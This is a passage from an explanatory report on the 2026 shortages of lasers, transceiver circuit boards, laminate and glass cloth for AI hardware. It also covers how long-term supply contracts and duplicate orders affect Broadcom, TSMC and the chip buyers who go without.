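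These percentages may overstate the shortage, because several transceiver makers may request lasers for the same data centre, just as chip designers may make overlapping requests for TSMC's wafers. Lumentum's profits are stronger evidence of a shortage. Its gross margin rose from 37.8 to 50.4 per cent in the year to June, and it attributed part of the rise to higher prices. On 2 November it again described its capacity as effectively sold out, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Lumentum Q1 2027* (2026).

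Broadcom expected the optical supply problems to ease by 2027, according to DIGITIMES's report on the March briefing. That now looks too early for lasers. New capacity should help some buyers in 2027, but there is little sign in Lumentum's order book of a general recovery before 2028.

### New factories and blank wafers

Coherent is expanding mainly by moving from 3-inch to 6-inch wafers, which have about four times the area. Many manufacturing steps process a whole wafer at once, so each run produces more lasers. PIC Magazine's *Coherent ramps InP capacity* reports that the company expected its output to double in the year to September 2026 and to double again by the end of 2027. The first doubling was about a quarter ahead of the schedule Coherent had given earlier in the year. Yields were also better on the larger wafers.

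Lumentum is adding equipment to its two Japanese fabs. In March it also bought a fab in Greensboro, North Carolina, which it is converting from gallium arsenide to indium phosphide. It expects the first revenue from the site in early 2028, almost two years after the purchase, and full production between the end of that year and 2029. Hurlston said in October that new capacity generally takes three to five years.

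He also said that Lumentum had raised the capacity of its main plant near Tokyo twelvefold in two years. This is hard to reconcile with the 80 per cent growth in revenue from its components division, which includes lasers, in the year to June. The twelvefold increase may refer to one product line, or to equipment that is not yet in full production.

Money does not seem to be the main limit. Nvidia invested $2 billion each in Lumentum and Coherent in 2026. Lumentum spent $167 million on plant and equipment in the quarter to June, so $2 billion would cover three years at that rate. It ended the quarter with $2.7 billion in cash and short-term investments. According to 张, Hurlston said large cloud companies were also willing to help pay for new capacity.

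The investments may matter more for who gets the lasers. Nvidia, Broadcom's largest competitor in AI chips, now has a stake in both leading suppliers. Broadcom makes its own lasers, which gives its customers an alternative.

More factories will also need more blank indium phosphide wafers. In July Lumentum agreed to pay AXT, a Californian company, two deposits of $43.5 million to reserve supplies until the end of 2031. Lumentum already had a Japanese supplier. Hurlston said in August that he was fairly comfortable with this arrangement, but Lumentum might need more help within a quarter or two if demand kept growing at the same pace.

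AXT makes its wafers in China, which began requiring export licences for indium phosphide in February 2025. Lumentum's second source therefore depends partly on decisions by Chinese officials. The controls look more like a risk to the expansion than the main cause of the 2026 shortage, since Hurlston blamed growing demand for the widening gap.

### Broadcom's interest in the shortage

A laser shortage both hurts and helps Broadcom. Transceiver makers that can't get lasers need fewer of the DSPs that Ramachandran's division sells, but the scarcity also makes the lasers from another Broadcom division more valuable.

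On the September results call, Hock Tan said that Broadcom was rapidly expanding its capacity to make EMLs, VCSELs and CW lasers, according to StatementDog. He gave no production figures. Much of the indium phosphide expansion presumably has to happen in Pennsylvania, the only source of wafers for Broadcom's fibre-optic products.

Ramachandran was thus partly describing his own company's market, but Coherent's lost sales and Lumentum's prices both support his account. They are weaker evidence of how badly the shortage affected Broadcom. When Tan listed the company's supply bottlenecks in September, he named advanced wafers, substrates and high-bandwidth memory but not lasers. Making its own lasers may have protected Broadcom from a shortage that held back its DSP customers.

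### Whether co-packaged optics would save lasers

Silicon photonics already reduces the number of lasers in a transceiver. In the example above, using CW lasers halves the number. But Lumentum makes CW lasers and EMLs in the same fabs, and by August it could not meet demand for either. Switching to silicon photonics makes the supply of indium phosphide go further, but transceivers still need it.

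Co-packaged optics moves the optical parts into the same package as the switch or accelerator. The electrical signal then travels millimetres or centimetres instead of crossing a circuit board, which saves power. Lightwave's *Lumentum's CEO expects co-packaged optics (CPO) interest to accelerate* describes the technology as a way to build clusters across several racks. An intermediate design, near-packaged optics, puts the optical parts on the board beside the chip.

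Lasers wear out faster when they are hot, and replacing one inside an expensive package would be difficult. Many designs therefore keep the lasers in a separate plug-in module and bring the light to the package through fibres. Lumentum sells 400-milliwatt lasers for this purpose, and 120- and 150-milliwatt lasers for other designs. If each lane needs 50 milliwatts, a 400-milliwatt laser can feed eight lanes and a 120-milliwatt one only two.

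The saving disappears if light also replaces copper in the scale-up network, where accelerators exchange far more data. The next table applies invented figures to the three-level network from the earlier example. It assumes that scale-up links carry nine times as much data as each accelerator's scale-out port and pass through one level of switches, and that a high-power laser takes up four times as much wafer area as an EML or an ordinary CW laser.

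| Optical links | Lanes per accelerator | Lasers per accelerator | Wafer area, measured in EMLs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scale-out, transceivers with EMLs | 48 | 48 | 48 |
| Scale-out, transceivers with CW lasers | 48 | 24 | 24 |
| Scale-out, co-packaged with high-power lasers | 48 | 6 | 24 |
| Scale-out and scale-up, co-packaged with high-power lasers | 192 | 24 | 96 |

Co-packaging cuts the number of lasers per accelerator from 48 to six if it replaces only transceivers that use EMLs. If it also replaces scale-up copper, the number rises to 24, and those lasers use twice as much indium phosphide as the original 48. Better high-power lasers could reduce that amount, while low yields would increase it.

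Lumentum expects the extra demand to outweigh any saving. On the August call, Hurlston described near-packaged optics as "completely additive" for his company (Statementdog). Lumentum sells lasers, so he has an interest in saying this, but the company's second large order for near- or co-packaged optics came with more than $5 billion in purchase commitments, according to 24/7 Wall St.

Neither design could have eased the shortage in 2026. Lumentum expects its largest customers to need many more high-power lasers from the second half of 2027, before they install co-packaged scale-up links in 2028. Borecraft reports that manufacturing yields and repairs still hinder wider use, and that Tan expects copper to remain viable inside the rack through 2028.

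Co-packaging would also change the demand on TSMC. Because the electrical path is so short, many designs don't need a separate DSP, which would free some advanced wafers and reduce the market for Ramachandran's own products. But TSMC's version stacks optical and electronic chips together, which would add work to packaging lines that were already short of capacity.

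## Circuit boards and the materials in them

A transceiver maker that has its lasers and DSPs still needs a small circuit board to mount them on. Ramachandran called this board an "unexpected" bottleneck. TSMC's factories do not make it, so new TSMC fabs will not shorten the wait.

### How factories make a multilayer board

A board maker starts with copper-clad laminate, a stiff sheet of glass cloth and hardened resin with copper foil on both faces. Workers coat the copper with a light-sensitive film, project the wiring pattern onto it and etch away the copper that the film does not protect. This makes a thin board with two layers of wiring. To get more layers, they stack several of these boards and separate them with sheets of prepreg, which is glass cloth soaked in half-cured resin. A heated press melts the resin and then hardens it, bonding the stack into one board.

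Machines then drill holes and plate their walls with copper to connect the layers. A hole that runs through the whole board takes up space on every layer, so dense boards also use laser-drilled holes that join only neighbouring layers. The maker adds those layers a pair at a time and repeats the pressing, drilling and plating for each pair. Production at Zhen Ding, a large Taiwanese board maker, involves more than 130 steps, according to the website t.media.

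A typical board has around 12 layers, but boards for AI servers are moving to 40 to 60 layers or more. These figures come from the Global Electronics Association's industry alert of 18 November, *Growing Shortages Across the PCB Supply Chain* (2026), as summarised in Evertiq's *PCB shortage could rival 2021 chip crisis, industry association warns* (2026). A 48-layer board takes roughly four times as much laminate, foil and cloth as a 12-layer board of the same size, so demand for materials can rise steeply even if the number of boards doesn't.

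### What sets transceiver boards apart

The board in a 1.6-terabit transceiver is only a few centimetres long but carries eight 200-gigabit lanes in each direction, so its copper lines have to be very narrow. Ordinary etching is bad at making such lines because the chemicals remove copper sideways as well as down. If they remove half a micrometre from each side of a line for every micrometre of depth, etching through foil 18 micrometres thick takes 18 micrometres off the width, leaving a 30-micrometre line only 12 micrometres wide. The maker could start with a wider line, but that leaves less room for the gap beside it.

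Makers of these boards therefore use the modified semi-additive process, or mSAP. They start with copper about 2 micrometres thick, mask the places where there should be no lines, and plate more copper onto the rest. A brief etch then clears the thin copper between the lines and takes only about 2 micrometres off their width. The width must be accurate because a line that is too wide or too narrow reflects part of the signal.

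The board also has to absorb very little of the signal. Engineers estimate the loss in the insulating material, in decibels per centimetre, as

loss ≈ 0.91 × f × √ε × tan δ,

where f is the frequency in gigahertz, ε measures how much the material slows the signal and tan δ how much energy it absorbs. A lane that sends 100 billion levels per second needs frequencies up to about 50 gigahertz. With typical values for ordinary laminate (ε of 4.2 and tan δ of 0.02), 5 centimetres of board cost 9.3 decibels, and only 12 per cent of the signal's power gets through. With values for a very good laminate (3.2 and 0.002), the loss is 0.8 decibels and 83 per cent gets through.

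Few companies can make such boards. Wallstreetcn says that they come mainly from makers of chip substrates and advanced phone boards, and that AI substrates compete for some of the same mSAP capacity. It also says that buyers need more than six months to approve a new supplier. These explanations are the outlet's, not Broadcom's, but Zhen Ding's half-year results support part of them. The company said in August that 1.6-terabit transceivers require mSAP and that demand for their boards exceeded global supply, according to the trade site I-Connect007. Zhen Ding sells these boards and benefits if they seem scarce, though it also said that customers were already reserving capacity for 2027.

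### Why the shortage was "unexpected"

Ramachandran does not explain the word in Lee's account. The most likely reason is that nobody plans years ahead for a part that normally arrives in six weeks. Chip designers had learned to reserve wafers and memory early, but a transceiver maker could order boards when it needed them. The board is also presumably a small part of the cost of a module, which sells for about $800 according to a Goldman Sachs estimate reported by Yicai.

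Industry-wide forecasts also gave little warning of the squeeze. In January the Taiwan Printed Circuit Association (TPCA) expected the value of global circuit board output to grow by 13.9 per cent in 2026, to $105.2 billion (*AI Reshapes the Industry Landscape*, 2026). This healthy growth rate is an average across all kinds of board. If Wallstreetcn is right about the shared production lines, part of the squeeze came from demand for substrates, which buyers of transceiver boards had little reason to follow.

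Companies that bought laminate had more warning than people who bought finished boards, who were surprised by a shortage that had been building among their suppliers for at least two months. Related headlines listed with Wang (2026), *AI demand strains PCB supply chains, lead times stretch past 20 weeks*, show that by 20 January a shortage of glass cloth had led laminate makers to ban changes to orders. On 27 March, three days after the briefing, another headline reported a six-month wait for laminate and quotas for customers.

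### From six weeks to six months

If a factory works through its orders in turn,

lead time = orders waiting ÷ output per week.

At a lead time of six weeks, the queue equals six weeks of output. Six months is 26 weeks, so at constant output the queue must have grown 26/6, or about 4.3 times. (Wallstreetcn's subheading calls the increase tenfold, which is wrong.)

When orders exceed output by 20 per cent, the queue grows each week by a fifth of a week's output. It has to grow by 20 weeks of output, which takes 20/0.2, or 100 weeks. The table gives the result for other rates, starting from a six-week wait.

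| Orders exceed output by | Wait after one year | Time for the wait to reach 26 weeks |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 11 weeks | 200 weeks |
| 20% | 16 weeks | 100 weeks |
| 50% | 32 weeks | 40 weeks |
| 100% | 58 weeks | 20 weeks |

A modest shortfall produces a long wait because unfilled orders pile up. In the 20 per cent case, the factory still makes five boards for every six that customers order, yet the wait nearly triples in a year. The backlog remains even after orders fall to match output, so if that happened when the wait had reached 26 weeks, every new customer would still wait 26 weeks.

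The wait for transceiver boards can grow without any rise in demand. If a board maker moves a third of its mSAP capacity to substrates while orders for transceiver boards stay the same, the wait immediately rises from six weeks to nine, because the maker is filling the same queue with two-thirds of the output. Orders then exceed output by 50 per cent, and the wait reaches 26 weeks after another 34 weeks.

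Shortening the queue is just as slow. If the maker later raises its output to 20 per cent above orders, it needs 94 weeks to cut the wait from 26 weeks back to six.

Figures for the wider board market suggest an imbalance of this size. According to Evertiq, the Global Electronics Association found that orders rose by 56.1 per cent in the year to September while shipments rose by 13.3 per cent. If the two were equal a year earlier, orders had reached 1.38 times shipments by September. A gap that opened steadily over the year would have added about ten weeks to the wait, which is consistent with the association's figure of 16 to 20 weeks or more for boards with many layers. The calculation probably overstates the imbalance, because price rises affect new orders before shipments and some buyers order the same boards twice.

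Many boards can still arrive when lead times are long. A transceiver maker that ordered in March for September could have received its boards on time, and output may have grown as well. The Chinese company Zhongji InnoLight increased its revenue by 172 per cent in the third quarter of 2026, to 27.8 billion yuan, with rising shipments of 800-gigabit and 1.6-terabit transceivers, according to DIGITIMES's *Zhongji InnoLight revenue and profit more than double in 3Q26* (2026). The board shortage may have limited InnoLight's sales, but they still grew very fast. The shortage must have been harder on companies that had not ordered early.

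### Laminate and copper foil

Laminate supply limits how fast board makers can work. Elite Material of Taiwan is the largest laminate supplier, with 18.9 per cent of the world market in 2025, according to I-Connect007. t.media reports that lead times stretched to 24 weeks, and that Elite Material was the first company to qualify for M9, the grade with the strictest requirements for AI boards. Most AI boards in early 2026 used M8, the grade below.

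I-Connect007 also reports a forecast that laminate sales will rise from $16.0 billion in 2025 to $21.5 billion in 2026. Based on TPCA's figures for boards, laminate sales would rise from 17 to 20 per cent of the value of all boards. The increase comes partly from higher prices and partly from a shift to better grades.

The shortage also reached ordinary laminate. TechRadar's *First RAM, now circuit boards* cites a German board maker, ILFA, which said in March that the wait for the standard type, FR-4, had grown from a few days to around four weeks. Suppliers that convert lines to AI grades make less of the standard material, which affects customers far outside the AI industry.

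Fast boards need unusually smooth copper foil. At 50 gigahertz, the current flows in the outer 0.3 micrometres of the copper. Foil makers normally roughen the surface so that the resin grips it, but if the bumps are larger than this depth, the current has to follow them, and the longer path wastes energy. Smooth foil avoids this loss but is harder to bond to the resin.

By November 2025, Japan's Mitsui Kinzoku, which makes copper foil for circuit boards, had raised its expansion plans three times within a year, according to DIGITIMES. Its next plant, in Malaysia, will not start production until April 2031, Evertiq reports. The company presumably expects demand to outlast the present shortage, since it is committing to a plant so far ahead.

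### Two kinds of glass cloth

Special glass cloth comes in two main kinds, which go mostly into different products, though reports on the shortage often treat them as one material.

Low-expansion glass, which the Japanese company Nittobo sells as T-glass, goes mainly into chip substrates. It reduces the difference in expansion between the chip and the substrate, which makes large packages warp. TrendForce puts the glass's expansion at 2.8 parts per million per degree. Across a 100 mm substrate heated by 200 degrees, it would grow 0.056 mm, close to silicon's 0.052 mm. Ordinary glass, at about 5.4 parts per million, would grow 0.108 mm. Resin and copper make the finished substrate expand more than the glass alone, but the stiff, stable glass cloth limits their expansion.

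High-speed circuit boards use low-loss glass because it absorbs less of the signal than ordinary glass. Nittobo calls its versions NE-glass and NER-glass. Some of the newest laminates use quartz cloth, which absorbs even less.

Nittobo has about 90 per cent of the T-glass market and 60 to 70 per cent of the NER-glass market, according to TrendForce's *Glass Fiber Cloth* (2026). The T-glass shortage therefore helps explain the substrate problems that Hock Tan described in September. It probably explains less of the wait for transceiver boards, which depend more on low-loss cloth and mSAP capacity.

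To make either kind, a factory melts the glass in a furnace, draws it through tiny holes into filaments much thinner than a hair, twists these into yarn and weaves the yarn into cloth. Sean (2026) says in *What Does Nittobo Do?* that new yarn furnaces are the bottleneck in expansion. If so, extra looms alone will not help much. TrendForce reports that the Taiwanese company Nan Ya Plastics is to weave 20 per cent of Nittobo's special cloth by 2027. Nan Ya will still need yarn to do this.

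Nittobo has enlarged its plans for T-glass several times:

| Date of report | Plan |
|---|---|
| September 2025 | Invest ¥15 billion and triple capacity by 2027 |
| August 2026 | Reach three times the capacity of the year to March 2026 by the year to March 2029 |
| November 2026 | Invest another ¥20 billion and reach 3.6 times that capacity by fiscal 2029, the year to March 2030 |

The plans in the table come from *Nittobo to triple T-Glass cloth capacity by 2027* (Wang and Strom), *Nittobo Raises FY2027 Net Profit Forecast by JPY 3B* (TrendForce) and *Nittobo's T-Glass supply crunch deepens despite 3.6-fold capacity expansion plan* (Li, 2026). Either the tripling has slipped by more than a year or the first date was for the start of production on the new lines. In April 2026 TrendForce expected no new capacity before mid-2027. The investment added in November will raise capacity by only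 a further 20 per cent, and not until the last year of the plan. Nittobo's president, Hisanobu Hayashi, said in August that "even this expansion will not be enough".

Nittobo has some reason for caution. According to the Japanese business magazine Toyo Keizai, the company first expanded to supply 5G networks, but demand from them was lower than it had hoped. Demand from AI later filled the new capacity.

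Rivals are entering the market. Asahi Kasei of Japan announced its entry in April, according to a headline in DIGITIMES's *NEWS TAGGED NITTOBO*. Taiwan Glass and Fulltech are moving into T-glass but struggle with scale and yields, according to t.media, which expects China's Grace Fabric to help from 2027. TPCA says supply cannot rise quickly, partly because customers have to test each new cloth before they accept it (I-Connect007). Another approach is to avoid the scarce cloth. The American company ACCM is expanding a Wisconsin plant that makes insulating materials without T-glass or quartz, according to Evertiq's *ACCM expands US capacity for AI substrate materials* (2026).

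Prices rose throughout the supply chain in 2026. The figures below come from a customer notice by Panasonic Industry (2026) and TrendForce's *Raw Material Inflation Deepens* (2026).

| Supplier | Product | Price rise | Effective |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nittobo | T-glass | 30% | During 2026 |
| Panasonic Industry | Standard laminate | 30% | 1 May |
| Panasonic Industry | Low-loss laminate (MEGTRON) | 20% | 1 May |
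| Fulltech | Ordinary glass cloth | 30% | 1 July |
| Fulltech | FLD2 glass cloth | 15% | 1 July |

Panasonic raised the price of its standard laminate more than that of its low-loss laminate, and Fulltech's largest price increase was also for its ordinary cloth. The same increase in yarn or energy costs is a larger percentage of a cheap product's price, and ordinary grades had also become scarce.

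TrendForce adds that Nittobo raised the price of its electronic-grade glass by 20 per cent in 2025. However, Wang and Li, in *Nittobo material price hikes exclude AI server-grade glass fabric*, reported that the 2025 increase did not apply to the cloth for chip substrates. In August 2026 Nittobo said that its planned T-glass increases were largely complete and that it planned no more. By November a broker was predicting further increases as new capacity starts up, according to 中财网's *日东纺AI电子布量利双升 T布涨价在即* (2026). The same article puts the operating margin of Nittobo's electronic materials business at 50 per cent for July to September, against the 36 per cent implied by the company's August targets for the full year. Margins that high suggest customers still had few alternatives.

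### What board makers are adding

Zhen Ding has 13 plants under construction and another 16 in planning, and has budgeted NT$80 billion for investment in 2026 (I-Connect007). It is building in Thailand and in the Chinese cities of Huai'an and Shenzhen, and will open the new capacity in phases between 2026 and 2030. It expects its revenue from transceiver boards to more than double in 2026 and aims to be the largest supplier of high-end transceiver boards by 2027.

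One of these projects shows how little factory space transceiver boards need. Zhen Ding's Chinese subsidiary, Avary, plans to spend 12.7 billion yuan on a plant that would make about 655,600 square metres of AI-server and transceiver boards a year, according to Yicai. LightCounting's forecast of more than 100 million fast transceivers over five years averages about 20 million a year. If each needs a board of 15 square centimetres, together they need 30,000 square metres a year, less than 5 per cent of what this plant should produce. A few well-equipped lines could therefore add a lot to the supply of transceiver boards, provided their owners don't use them for server boards or substrates instead. This makes Ramachandran's lack of concern easier to understand.

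Yicai reports that the optical projects announced in the third quarter generally take one to three years to build. Avary announced its plant in early July, so on that schedule production would start between mid-2027 and mid-2029.

Production equipment is also in short supply. Unimicron's chairman, S.C. Chien, told a trade show in Taipei in October that the wait for some key machines had reached 30 months (TechRadar). A machine ordered that month with that wait would arrive in April 2029. He also warned that supplies of low-expansion glass cloth, laminate and the insulating film for substrates could fall about 20 per cent short of demand in 2027. With a shortfall that size, if board makers ordered all the laminate they needed, unfilled orders would equal 25 per cent of the year's supply, adding 13 weeks to the queue by the end of the year.

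The association estimates that companies have put at least $10 billion into new board plants in South-East Asia over three years, and at least as much into plants in China. These plants need the same scarce laminate and cloth as the existing ones, so some may open without enough material to run at full capacity.

Investors worry about overcapacity instead. Shares of Chinese optical companies fell sharply on 28 September, and Yicai attributes the worry to the short life of each product. Sales of 1.6-terabit transceivers may peak in 2027 and start giving way to 3.2-terabit models in 2028, before some of the new plants reach full output. The risk seems smaller for boards than for complete transceivers, since Zhen Ding expects the next generation to need mSAP too.

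### Waiting times in late 2026

No published figure shows how long buyers were waiting for transceiver boards at the end of 2026. Reports on other boards do not indicate that waits had shortened.

| Date | Product | Reported wait | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Transceiver boards | Six months, up from about six weeks | Lee |
| June | Circuit boards | More than 20 weeks | Wang |
| July | Boards from one Chinese maker for AI | No delivery before 2028 for orders placed after 10 July | Evertiq |
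| October | Some orders at one board maker | Up to 30 months | TechRadar |
| November | Boards with many layers | 16–20 weeks or more | Evertiq |

The November figure is not evidence of improvement since June, because the two figures may cover different boards. The 30-month figure widely reported in the autumn is a poor guide to the whole market because, as TechRadar points out, it came from one unnamed supplier and applied to only some of its orders.

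Zhen Ding's sales are the closest evidence for transceiver boards. According to *PCB manufacturer Zhen Ding Tech sets new revenue record* (Wang, 2026), the company had record revenue in October and expected its best quarter of the year, with demand for transceiver boards still strong. Rising output would shorten the wait if orders had stopped growing, but Zhen Ding did not report that they had.

Ramachandran expected the small boards to become easier to get in 2027. But the association expects the general shortage to last at least through the first half of 2027, with no meaningful relief before mid-2028. It is also asking governments to subsidise board factories, which gives it a reason to stress the danger. Even so, it wants any support designed so that new plants can survive a fall in demand in 2027, in case some customers are now buying ahead.

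## Long-term contracts, and who goes without

Customers who fear a shortage can order early or sign a contract that reserves supply for several years. Ramachandran said in March that many customers were signing contracts for up to three or four years. A week earlier, the memory maker Samsung had said it was working with major customers on contracts of three to five years, Lee reports.

### How a long-term agreement works

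Companies rarely publish these contracts, but most share a few terms. In a hypothetical example with invented numbers, a chip designer agrees to buy 10,000 wafers a quarter for three years at $20,000 each, for a total of $2.4 billion.

- The designer commits to a minimum volume. If the minimum is 80 per cent and it takes only 6,000 wafers in one quarter, it still has to pay for 8,000. The 2,000 wafers it doesn't take cost it $40 million.
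- It pays part of the price in advance, much as Lumentum agreed to pay deposits for AXT's laser wafers. A deposit of 20 per cent gives the foundry $480 million to spend on tools, and the foundry later takes $4,000 off the price of each wafer.
- The two sides agree on a fixed price or on a formula that follows the foundry's costs. A fixed price protects the designer if the market rises, and the foundry if it falls.
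- In return, the foundry reserves capacity and promises delivery dates. If it delivers only 7,000 wafers in a quarter, it might owe the designer a credit of 10 per cent of the price of the missing 3,000, or $6 million.

If the designer makes a profit of $30,000 on each wafer's worth of chips, the missing wafers would cost it $90 million, 15 times the credit. Such contracts also tend to excuse the supplier after an earthquake or a government order. The designer gets higher priority, but its supply can still fall short.

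### Broadcom's commitments and stocks

Broadcom's unconditional purchase commitments with more than a year to run rose from $54 million on 1 February 2026 to $128.1 billion on 3 May, of which $55.2 billion was for fiscal 2027 and $72.9 billion for fiscal 2028 (Broadcom, 2026). Over the same three months, customers' firm commitments to Broadcom, which also cover software, rose from $45.0 billion to $164.6 billion, partly because of a new long-term contract for custom AI accelerators.

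Hock Tan said on 4 March that supply was secure through 2028. If he was relying on these contracts, most of them were less than five weeks old or still unsigned at the time.

Broadcom counts a purchase as unconditional if the contract is legally binding and sets a fixed or minimum quantity, a price and an approximate date. It leaves out contracts it can cancel without penalty and those with a year or less to run, so the total excludes most of its orders for 2026.

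The filing does not name the suppliers or the products. The $55.2 billion for fiscal 2027 looks high for chip parts alone. Broadcom expected about $115 billion of AI revenue that year, and in the quarter to May its semiconductor costs were about 30 per cent of semiconductor revenue. At that rate, its costs on that AI revenue would be about $35 billion. The other $20 billion could be for the extra memory in newer XPUs, for complete racks, or for parts that Broadcom will use in 2028.

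Broadcom's inventory also grew, from $2.27 billion in November 2025 to $4.33 billion in May.

| Inventory | 2 November 2025 | 1 February 2026 | 3 May 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finished goods | $0.68 billion | $0.84 billion | $1.86 billion |
| Partly finished goods | $1.28 billion | $1.54 billion | $1.80 billion |
| Raw materials | $0.31 billion | $0.58 billion | $0.67 billion |
| Total | $2.27 billion | $2.96 billion | $4.33 billion |

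More than half of the increase in Broadcom's inventory was in finished goods, whereas a company hoarding scarce parts would mainly add raw materials. Broadcom attributes the increase to the larger accelerator shipments it expected, and later figures support that explanation. In May, the inventory was enough for about 74 days at that quarter's cost of sales. By 2 August, it had risen slightly to $4.52 billion, but sales had grown so much that this would last only about 54 days.

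### What the contracts do not secure

Broadcom has to buy $128.1 billion worth, but it does not say in the filing what its suppliers owe in return. That may be why it can also say there that it generally has no long-term capacity commitments with its manufacturers. A customer can be obliged to pay for wafers while the foundry keeps some freedom over when it delivers them.

Broadcom warns that TSMC could favour other customers. It also says that its materials suppliers have extended lead times, limited supplies, rationed products, raised prices and favoured other buyers, and it mentions memory chips in particular. These are reports of past events, whereas the risk section of a filing often covers things that may never happen.

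A late delivery could cost Broadcom more than the lost sale. It has promised products to its own customers and says it might face lawsuits and have to pay significant damages if it can't supply them.

### How TSMC divides its wafers

On TSMC's April call, Wei denied that the company plays favourites. His claim is hard to check because TSMC does not publish how it allocates wafers. On the July call, he described a planning system that estimates demand from both the overall market and individual customers' plans.

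*American AI Companies Can't Get Enough Chips* (2026), a report by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, cites reports that Nvidia and Broadcom asked TSMC for extra capacity and that TSMC turned them down. Those reports date from January at the latest, so Broadcom had probably been refused capacity before Ramachandran described TSMC's limits. Google could not raise production of its AI chips to its 2026 target because it had not secured enough capacity, and analysts cut their forecast from four million chips to three million. CNAS attributes that cut to packaging.

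According to CNAS, TSMC has also kept capacity for Apple and other customers with a long record of steady demand, even at lower prices. This seems to conflict with Chiam and colleagues' view that TSMC puts AI ahead of consumer electronics, but both could be true if Apple is an exception among phone makers. A foundry that worries about an AI slump has good reason to keep a large customer whose orders don't depend on AI.

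These cases don't prove Wei wrong. TSMC also refused its largest AI customers, which is some evidence that it treats customers evenly. But rewarding reliable customers is also a preference. According to reports that CNAS cites, by spring customers had booked both TSMC's N2 capacity through 2028 and an Arizona fab that TSMC had not started to build. A company that asked in 2026 for wafers in 2027 would have found most of them taken, even if TSMC treated every request alike.

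### How duplicate orders build up

Buyers who expect a supplier to ration them have a reason to order more than they need. Suppose four chip designers each need 25,000 wafers a quarter, but the foundry can make only 80,000 and divides them in proportion to orders. In the first quarter the designers order what they need, and each receives 20,000. Each then expects to get 80 per cent of its next order, so it orders 31,250. Because all four do this, the foundry fills only 64 per cent of each order, and they order even more the next quarter.

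In the table, a new fab opens in the fifth quarter. For simplicity, unmet demand does not carry over from one quarter to the next.

| Quarter | Wafers needed | Wafers ordered | Capacity | Share of orders filled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100,000 | 100,000 | 80,000 | 80% |
| 2 | 100,000 | 125,000 | 80,000 | 64% |
| 3 | 100,000 | 156,000 | 80,000 | 51% |
| 4 | 100,000 | 195,000 | 80,000 | 41% |
| 5 | 100,000 | 244,000 | 130,000 | 53% |
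| 6 | 100,000 | 70,000 | 130,000 | 100% |

By the fourth quarter the foundry seems to be short of 115,000 wafers, although the real gap is still 20,000. All four designers inflated their orders equally, so none of them has gained any extra wafers. When the new fab opens, the designers receive 30,000 more wafers than they can use. They store these and order only 70,000 in the next quarter. Orders have fallen by 71 per cent although real demand has not changed, and almost half of the foundry's capacity is idle.

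Something similar happened during the COVID-19 pandemic. Carmakers cancelled chip orders in 2020 and then could not get their places in the queue back when sales recovered, which by one estimate cost the industry $210 billion of revenue in 2021. According to CNAS, chipmakers expanded, but customers had been ordering the same chips twice, and the chipmakers ended up with idle capacity and heavy losses.

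TSMC is better protected than most suppliers against inflated orders, because it checks on data centres and because a customer can't order leading-edge wafers for a chip it hasn't designed. Makers of more standard parts, such as memory, lasers and some circuit boards, are more exposed because a buyer can place the same order with several of them and cancel all but one.

### Whether binding contracts stop the exaggeration

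A contract makes it more expensive to exaggerate an order, but doing so may still be profitable. In the same example, suppose three designers order the 25,000 wafers they each need and the fourth orders 34,000. The fourth then receives 25,000 instead of 20,000, which earns it an extra $150 million at a profit of $30,000 per wafer. If the shortage ends before delivery, however, it has ordered 9,000 wafers it does not need.

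Let p be the chance that the shortage lasts and L the loss if it ends. Exaggerating pays on average if

p × $150 million > (1 − p) × L.

| Terms | Loss if the shortage ends | Exaggerating pays if p is above |
|---|---|---|
| Free cancellation | None | 0% |
| Designer loses a 20% deposit | $36 million | 19% |
| Designer must buy all the wafers | $180 million | 55% |

In 2026 few buyers would have put the chance of continued shortage below 19 per cent, so a deposit of this size would have deterred hardly anyone. Even an unconditional contract would not deter a designer that was fairly sure the shortage would last. The last row may also overstate the loss, since the designer could use some of the spare wafers later. Broadcom is less able to do this because it makes XPUs for individual customers, and it warns that it may be unable to resell custom products to anyone else.

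If AI companies need fewer chips in 2028 than they expected, a foundry with long-term contracts keeps its deposits and minimum payments, and the customers that signed bear more of the loss. Broadcom's $128.1 billion of commitments in May was more than five times its $24.0 billion of cash in August. Its customers' own commitments offset much of this risk if the customers can pay, but Broadcom tells shareholders that some of its AI customers may lack the capital to pay for what they need.

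Lenders are now taking on part of the risk. On 8 June Broadcom arranged for an investor to take over agreements to buy racks of its accelerators and to lease the racks to a customer. The next day the investment company Apollo (2026) announced what appears to be the same deal, a $35 billion transaction with Broadcom and the investment firm Blackstone for more than one gigawatt of computing capacity. It was the first under a programme that the companies hope will finance more than 20 gigawatts.

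Broadcom still carries some of the risk because it guaranteed the customer's lease payments over five years, up to $29 billion. If the customer defaults, Broadcom can take over the lease or sell the racks to reduce its loss. But a default would be most likely after a fall in demand for AI computing, which would also lower the resale price of the racks. The prepaid contracts have thus moved much of the risk from the factories to Broadcom and its lenders.

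### Phone and PC makers

Consumer electronics companies seem to have suffered more from memory prices than from a lack of TSMC wafers. Some DRAM prices rose by more than 600 per cent in 2025, and those of flash memory, which stores files, by more than 300 per cent. CNAS cites forecasts that, as a result, the PC market would shrink by 11 per cent in 2026 and the smartphone market by 13 per cent. Wei said in both April and July that rising component prices were hurting consumer products and other price-sensitive markets.

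Falling phone sales also free up wafers that TSMC can supply to AI companies, so phone makers can lose capacity to AI companies without TSMC having to choose between them.

### Smaller chip designers

Long-term agreements put small companies at a disadvantage. A small company may not have the cash for a deposit, and it can't safely promise to buy fixed volumes for three years if its product might fail. It also has less to offer a foundry that values steady demand. CNAS says existing contracts often tie up production, so additional capacity is unavailable at any price. Even a well-funded start-up could therefore fail to get wafers.

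Few such companies have publicly described losing an allocation, so this is mostly an inference from how the contracts work. But if Google could not secure enough capacity for its 2026 target, a small designer is unlikely to have done better.

### AI developers and researchers

Rising rents for AI chips are good evidence that AI developers were short of computing power. Rents normally fall as faster chips appear, but in spring 2026 an H100, which Nvidia introduced in 2023, cost more to rent than it had several years earlier. Rents for the newer B200 rose by about 15 per cent between January and mid-March, to just over $5 an hour, according to an index that CNAS cites.

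Executives' statements also support this, although some of them sell chips or were seeking support for more spending. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said in April that the company's most intense internal discussions were about which teams got computing power. On 24 March, the day of Broadcom's briefing, OpenAI's chief operating officer, Brad Lightcap, named memory as the bottleneck. Lightcap and Ramachandran may both have been right, since their companies were buying different things.

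A developer without enough chips can limit how much customers use its models, raise prices, train smaller models or do less research. In March Anthropic tightened its usage limits at busy times of day. The shortage held the company back, but its annualised revenue still rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in about four months.

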